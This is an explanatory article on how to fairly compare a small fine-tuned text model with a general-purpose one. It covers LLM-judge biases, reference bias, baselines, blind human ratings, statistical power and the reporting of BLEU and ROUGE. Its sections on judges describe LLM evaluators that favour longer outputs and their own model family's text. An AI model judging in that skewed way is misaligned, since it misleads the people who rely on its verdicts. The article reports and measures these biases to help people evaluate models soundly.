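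Length is harder to deal with. Zhang and colleagues had a model write pairs of translations, one longer than the other, and kept the 1,759 pairs that two professional annotators both judged equal in quality. A fair evaluator should pick the longer one half the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it in 59.4% of comparisons for translations out of English and 57.8% for translations into English. Two small open judges, based on Llama and Qwen, picked it close to 50% of the time. The learned metrics tended to favour the shorter translation, and MetricX-24 did so 56.4% of the time for translations out of English.

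Suppose a small model and a general-purpose model write equally well, but the general-purpose model always writes a little more and the judge has Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias. The general-purpose model would win about 590 of 1,000 comparisons. With an unbiased judge, its wins would rarely fall outside 470 to 530, so the difference would be clearly significant on a standard test. Running more comparisons would make this false difference more significant.

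The best-known bias is *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour its own output. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng fine-tuned models to be better or worse at recognising their own news summaries. The better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them.

Gao and colleagues found that the bias extends to other models in the same family. They had the November 2024 version of GPT-4o judge translations by the August version, and Qwen2.5 judge translations by Qwen2. Both judges chose their own family's translations more often than the human annotators did, on every criterion and for both source languages. Gao and colleagues suggest that a model is exposed to a lot of its own text in the later stages of training, so it assigns a higher probability to text with the same patterns.

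If that is the cause, self-preference works much like reference bias, except that scores depend on similarity to the judge's own style instead of the references' style. The general-purpose model then usually has the advantage, which should be largest when the judge and the model it scores come from the same company.

Such a preference might explain why both judges in Priyanka and colleagues' study ranked T5-large last. T5-large's sentences may have been worse, or they may have been equally good but less like a large model's.

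### A judge that ranked corrected machine text above human text

*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) used GPT-4.1 mini to check translations for errors without references, in separate passes for accuracy, fluency and consistency. The accuracy pass used the original and the translation, while the other two used only the translation. The paper then ranked every entry in 21 language pairs by its errors.

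People produced some of the entries, either by correcting machine translations or by translating from scratch. The corrected translations came first or second in all six language pairs that included them, with an average rank of 1.3, while the from-scratch translations had an average rank of 13.3. Czech–German and Czech–Vietnamese had both kinds, and in each the corrected translation came first and the from-scratch one came fifteenth.

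Kim and colleagues offer two explanations. The judge may reward the polish that a second person adds by correcting a draft, in which case the ranking is fair. Or it may accept text that stays close to the structure of the original, as corrected machine output does, and penalise the freer choices of someone translating from scratch. In that case, the judge favours machine-like text even when a person has edited it, and any free, human-like translation would score worse. They say that only human ratings can distinguish between the two explanations.

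GPT-5.5 came third among the machine systems in their average ranking, but eighth in the human ratings that Kanojia and colleagues used. This gap would be consistent with self-preference, since the judge is also a GPT model. However, the two rankings cover different sets of language pairs, so the gap is at most weak evidence.

### Giving the judge the answer

An LLM judge may miss a mistake that it would have made itself. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with the translation of "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record" into Czech. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used the feminine word *sestry* for the nurses, although "men's world record" implies that they are men.

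Their *Last Translation Benchmark* gives the judge one or more written rules for each example, in this case that the word for "nurse" should not imply a woman. A translation passes if it satisfies every rule for that example, so length or a familiar style is much less likely to sway the verdict. Writing the rules requires a person who knows in advance what could go wrong. Contributors have written them for 3,456 examples in 109 languages. Since they chose examples that leading models get wrong, a model's pass rate does not estimate how well it translates ordinary text.

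## How should a small fine-tuned model and a general-purpose model be compared?

To compare a small fine-tuned model with a general-purpose one fairly, evaluators should write down their grading rules before grading any output, such as the rule that the Czech word for "nurse" should not imply a woman. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring before they choose a test, and check automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample. The guidance draws on an American draft that was announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and was open for comment until March 2026. Both documents cover automated tests in general, so they give little help with the problems that reference texts cause.

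### Write down what the text has to do

Suppose the Wisconsin road department has a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on its old plans and wants to know whether GPT-5 would write better ones. Its engineers should first list the features of the old plans, such as their length, headings and stock entries, and mark those a new plan must share. If they disagree about a feature, they can compare versions of a plan with and without it.

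Researchers need to list the task's requirements before they see any outputs. Otherwise, they may mistake a pattern in the fine-tuned model's outputs, such as 37-word sections, for a requirement. They then include the list in the general-purpose model's prompt and in the instructions for human judges.

### Give both models the same information

GPT-5's prompt should contain the list of requirements, a description of the usual length and layout, and several complete plans from the training data. Including three examples in the prompt closed most of the score gap in the Wisconsin study, so a comparison without examples would largely measure which model had been given examples of the format.

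The two models don't need identical prompts. NAAIMES calls for scoring every model the same way, but notes that a prompt that works badly for one model reveals little about what that model can do. A team that spent weeks on fine-tuning should also spend some time on the general-purpose model's prompt. It should try out prompts on inputs that aren't in the final test, because otherwise it will pick a prompt that happens to suit the test. NAAIMES calls tuning prompts on test inputs one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and suggests using two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% of the rest for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. Those shares are a rule of thumb, and a team with plenty of data can use a smaller share for tuning. The team should choose the prompt by reading the outputs, not by BLEU.

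Where possible, the team should also fine-tune the larger model on the same data. If the small model's lead then disappears, the lead came from the training data and not from the small model itself. If the provider of the larger model doesn't allow fine-tuning, the team can still find out which of its two options works better, but it can't draw conclusions about model size.

### Add simple baselines and a second writer

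A baseline is a very simple method whose score shows how many points a system can get without doing the task well. It can be the unchanged input for rewriting tasks, the article's first three sentences for news summaries, or the most similar old text for commit messages and road plans.

*Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023) compares the baseline of three copied sentences with published results on CNN/DailyMail. The baseline has a ROUGE-1 of 40.3, compared with 43.5 for T5 and 47.8 for BRIO. The T5 score comes from software settings that give slightly lower numbers, so T5's true lead over the baseline is a little wider. If a fine-tuned model beats GPT-5 by seven points but beats the baseline by only three, the scores are weak evidence of which model summarises better.

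As a second control, the team asks a competent person who has not seen the references to write texts for some of the test inputs, following the same instructions as the general-purpose model. It then scores these texts against the references with the same software. The result shows how a good writer scores when doing the same task in different words.

Human summaries of the same document can have surprisingly low ROUGE scores when compared with each other. *References Matter* (2025) took three datasets in which several people had summarised the same documents, and scored each summary against the others. The average ROUGE-L was 28.5 for CNN/DailyMail news articles, 27.5 for documents of twelve kinds, and 24.9 for very short news summaries. Three master's students also rated the human summaries of the twelve kinds of document. Average ratings ranged from 4.2 out of 5 for relevance to 4.7 for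 fluency, so these summaries were good despite their low ROUGE-L.

Suppose a fine-tuned summariser scores 45, the second writer 28 and GPT-5 26 (invented figures). GPT-5 is then about as far from the references as a competent person is, so its low score doesn't indicate a fault. The small model's 17-point lead over the second writer comes from matching the references more closely than good writing requires. If GPT-5 scored 12, though, the team should look for a real problem, such as outputs that are far too long or leave out the main point.

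A single second writer may have unusual habits, so two or three are better. The team should also record who the writers were, what instructions they had and how long they took. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* reviewed 115 human baselines and found that the usual methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to measure differences between people and models.

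A second writer's references can also be used in place of the original ones to rank the two models again. If their order changes, the original order was partly an accident of who wrote the references. *References Matter* repeatedly drew one human summary per document as the reference and ranked the systems each time. On the news and mixed datasets, the rankings by BLEU and ROUGE agreed only weakly to moderately from one draw to the next.

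### Measure format and content separately

In *Revisiting Instruction Fine-tuned Model Evaluation to Guide Industrial Applications*, Faysse, Viaud and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models on general instructions and up to 1,000 examples of one target task. With all 1,000 examples, ROUGE was 514% higher than with none, but human scores were only 12% higher. Most of the tasks had very short answers, such as whether a review is positive. A correct answer written as a full sentence gets a low ROUGE score when the reference is one word, so the difference between the ROUGE and human gains would be smaller for summaries.

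The models first learned the answer format, while the quality of their answers stayed flat or fell slightly, and only then got better at the task. Faysse and colleagues could teach the format even with machine-generated examples whose answers were random. Those examples contain no information about which answers are correct, so any ROUGE points gained from them come from format alone.

For the road plans, a short program can check the format by counting how many outputs have the right length, headings and terms. To check the content, an engineer lists the decisions and facts that a good plan for each test project must contain, and raters mark which of these each output includes and which of its statements are false. The list should come from the project description, not the old plan, or a model loses points for leaving out something that only the old plan's author thought of.

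Separate results also help the department decide what to do next. If GPT-5 gets the content right but writes sections that are too long, a better prompt may be enough. If the small model writes perfect headings but misses a lane closure, the problem is harder to fix.

### Have people compare the outputs blind

The most important step is to ask people who know the task which output they would rather use. They should see the source and both outputs, in random order and without the models' names. Obvious clues to which model wrote an output, such as an opening line that offers further help, should be removed beforehand. As in Microsoft's translation study, the raters should not see the reference. It helps to ask them about errors and omissions before their overall choice, since a fluent text can hide both.

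The test inputs should be newer than the training data of both models. Otherwise the general-purpose model may have trained on the published references, and the small model on near-copies of the test texts. For the road department, this means using projects that started after it collected the plans used for training.

An LLM judge can extend the comparison to more inputs once the team has checked its choices against people's on a sample. Such judges can favour longer answers or models from their own family, so the sample has to include outputs from the two models being compared.

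### How many pairs are enough?

*Power* is the chance that a test will detect a difference that exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, and they call a result significant if it would occur less than 5% of the time when there is no difference.

Suppose that people who have a preference choose the general-purpose model 60% of the time, and set aside the pairs they rate equal. If people had no preference between the models, the share of wins in $n$ pairs would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. The test calls a result significant when the share is more than 1.96 standard deviations from 0.5. If the true share is 0.6, the results vary around 0.6 with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}/\sqrt{n}$, or $0.49/\sqrt{n}$. For 80% of them to pass the threshold, the threshold has to be 0.84 of these standard deviations below 0.6:

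$$0.5 + 1.96 \cdot \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}} = 0.6 - 0.84 \cdot \frac{0.49}{\sqrt{n}}$$

This gives $\sqrt{n} = (0.98 + 0.412)/0.1 = 13.92$, so $n$ is about 194. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) uses a simpler formula that treats both standard deviations as $0.5/\sqrt{n}$ and gives about 196. The required number of pairs grows with the inverse square of the margin, so detecting a 55 to 45 preference takes about four times as many.

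The table shows what smaller tests can do. It uses an exact binomial test, which is slightly stricter than the formula.

| Pairs with a preference | Wins needed for significance | Chance of detecting a true 60–40 preference | Chance of detecting a true 70–30 preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 (75%) | 13% | 42% |
| 50 | 33 (66%) | 24% | 78% |
| 100 | 61 (61%) | 46% | 98% |
| 200 | 115 (57.5%) | 79% | over 99% |

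Twenty pairs are enough to detect a clearly worse model, since a true 80–20 preference comes out as statistically significant 80% of the time. They are too few to separate closer models. If one model wins 12 of 20, its true share of wins could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. Fifty pairs will usually reveal a 70–30 preference but miss a 60–40 one three times out of four.

Small tests also exaggerate the differences they detect, as Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) point out in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. With 20 pairs, a model must win at least 75% to reach significance, so if its true preference rate is 60%, any significant win overstates that rate by at least 15 points.

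Many published evaluations are too small. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a median of 100 generated texts per human evaluation, and a sample that size would detect a 60–40 preference less than half the time. A 60–40 preference isn't unusually small. Of the 34 Chatbot Arena model pairs Lee examined that had at least 200 clear votes, six were split 60–40 or closer.

Ties increase the number of pairs needed. The physicians in Van Veen and colleagues' study rated 45% of the pairs equal, and at that rate a comparison would need about 353 pairs to get 194 preferences. The report should give the share of ties, because a 60–40 preference among the remaining 55% means people chose one model in 33% of all pairs and the other in 22%.

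The pairs should also come from different inputs. Three engineers judging the same 65 plans produce 195 judgements, but these contain less information than judgements of 195 different plans, because all three engineers see the same output for each plan, and it may be unusually good or bad. The Wisconsin team kept about 84 plans for testing. With one pair per plan and no ties, it would have had about a 40% chance of detecting a 60–40 preference.

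Lee suggests using a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements to estimate the margin, then calculating the number of pairs needed. In Lee's example, a model wins 56% of 50 judgements, so a study would need about 731 judgements for 90% power. But that pilot result is compatible with a true share of 42% or 69%, so the estimate of 731 is very rough. Planning for the margin that would change the department's choice is safer. Card and colleagues similarly recommend calculating power for a range of possible margins.

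An inconclusive result does not show that the models are equally good. To claim that they are, the department has to decide beforehand the largest difference it would ignore, then collect enough pairs to rule out anything larger. An interval of five percentage points either side of an even split takes about 385 pairs in which one output is preferred.

### Reporting BLEU and ROUGE

Overlap scores can still be useful alongside the human results if readers can tell how the scores were calculated. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored one system's translations after preparing the text in several common ways, such as with different rules for splitting off punctuation. The BLEU score for the same translations changed by about a point on average and by up to 1.8 points. The number of references also matters. One English–Finnish system scored 22.0 against one reference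 and 25.3 against two.

Post released sacreBLEU, a program that prepares the text itself and prints a *signature*, a short line that records the test set, number of references, capitalisation, smoothing, word-splitting rule and software version. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), a review of 769 papers, notes that two sacreBLEU scores are comparable if their signatures match, but that papers often leave the signature out.

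ROUGE has worse reporting and software problems than BLEU. Grusky reviewed 2,834 papers that reported ROUGE scores and found that only 20% gave enough detail to reproduce them and 5% listed their settings. About a third named their software, and 76% of those citations were to packages that calculate some scores incorrectly. Grusky tested 17 packages against Lin's original program, and only one matched it on every score.

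Grusky also scored the three-sentence baseline under different settings.

| Change from the standard settings | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce words to their stems | +1.68 | +0.54 | +1.31 |
| Report recall instead of F1 | +10.88 | +5.00 | +9.92 |
| Leave the text undivided into sentences | 0 | 0 | −11.17 |
| Average gap between the top five models | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.53 |

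By combining a faulty package with carefully chosen settings, Grusky raised the baseline's ROUGE-1 from 40.3 to 73.9, far above every real model.

Sentence splitting could easily distort a comparison of the two kinds of model, because some ROUGE packages treat each line as a sentence. A model fine-tuned on bullet points may put each sentence on its own line, while a general-purpose model writes a paragraph. The general-purpose model would then lose ROUGE-L points for lacking line breaks. The team should split both models' outputs into sentences with the same program before scoring.

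In a guide to evaluating summaries, OpenAI recommends combining automatic metrics with human evaluation, but the guide's sample code installs the "rouge" package. Grusky tested version 1.0.1 of that package and found that at least 96% of its scores for individual summaries were wrong.

A team comparing a small fine-tuned model with GPT-5 should save both models' outputs and score them together, rather than compare the small model's published score with a new score for GPT-5. The team should then publish the outputs with the scoring software's name, version and settings.

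The comparison should also report a confidence interval for the difference between the two scores. A common method is the *bootstrap*, in which a program draws a new test set of the same size from the original, allowing repeats, and calculates the difference between the models' scores on it. After a thousand draws, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Card and colleagues estimate that a typical test set of 2,000 sentences has about a 75% chance of detecting a one-point difference in BLEU. The interval accounts only for chance in the choice of test items, not for any advantage a model gains from resembling the references.

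Finally, the team should give the average length of each model's outputs and of the references, so that readers can see how much of a gap in scores length alone could explain. If an output has $c$ words and the reference has $r$, the ROUGE-1 F1 score cannot exceed $2\min(c, r)/(c + r)$.

### What each result allows the team to say

The table assumes that the team gave both models the requirements and examples, and that "prefer" means a significant preference in the blind comparison.

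| Small model's overlap score | People's choice | What the team can say |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Prefer the small model | The small model writes better text for this task and these readers. The size of its BLEU or ROUGE lead doesn't show how much better. |
| Higher | Prefer the general-purpose model | The small model writes more like the references, and the general-purpose model writes better text. The references may be poor models to learn from. |
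| Higher | No clear preference | The small model writes more like the references. Nobody knows yet which text is better, unless the test was large enough to rule out a difference that matters. If it was, cost and speed can decide. |
| Lower | Prefer the small model | The small model is better despite its score, perhaps because it learned the job without copying the references' wording. |
| Lower | Prefer the general-purpose model | The general-purpose model is the better choice here. A fine-tuned model that can't even match its own references more closely may have had too little training, or training data unlike the test. |
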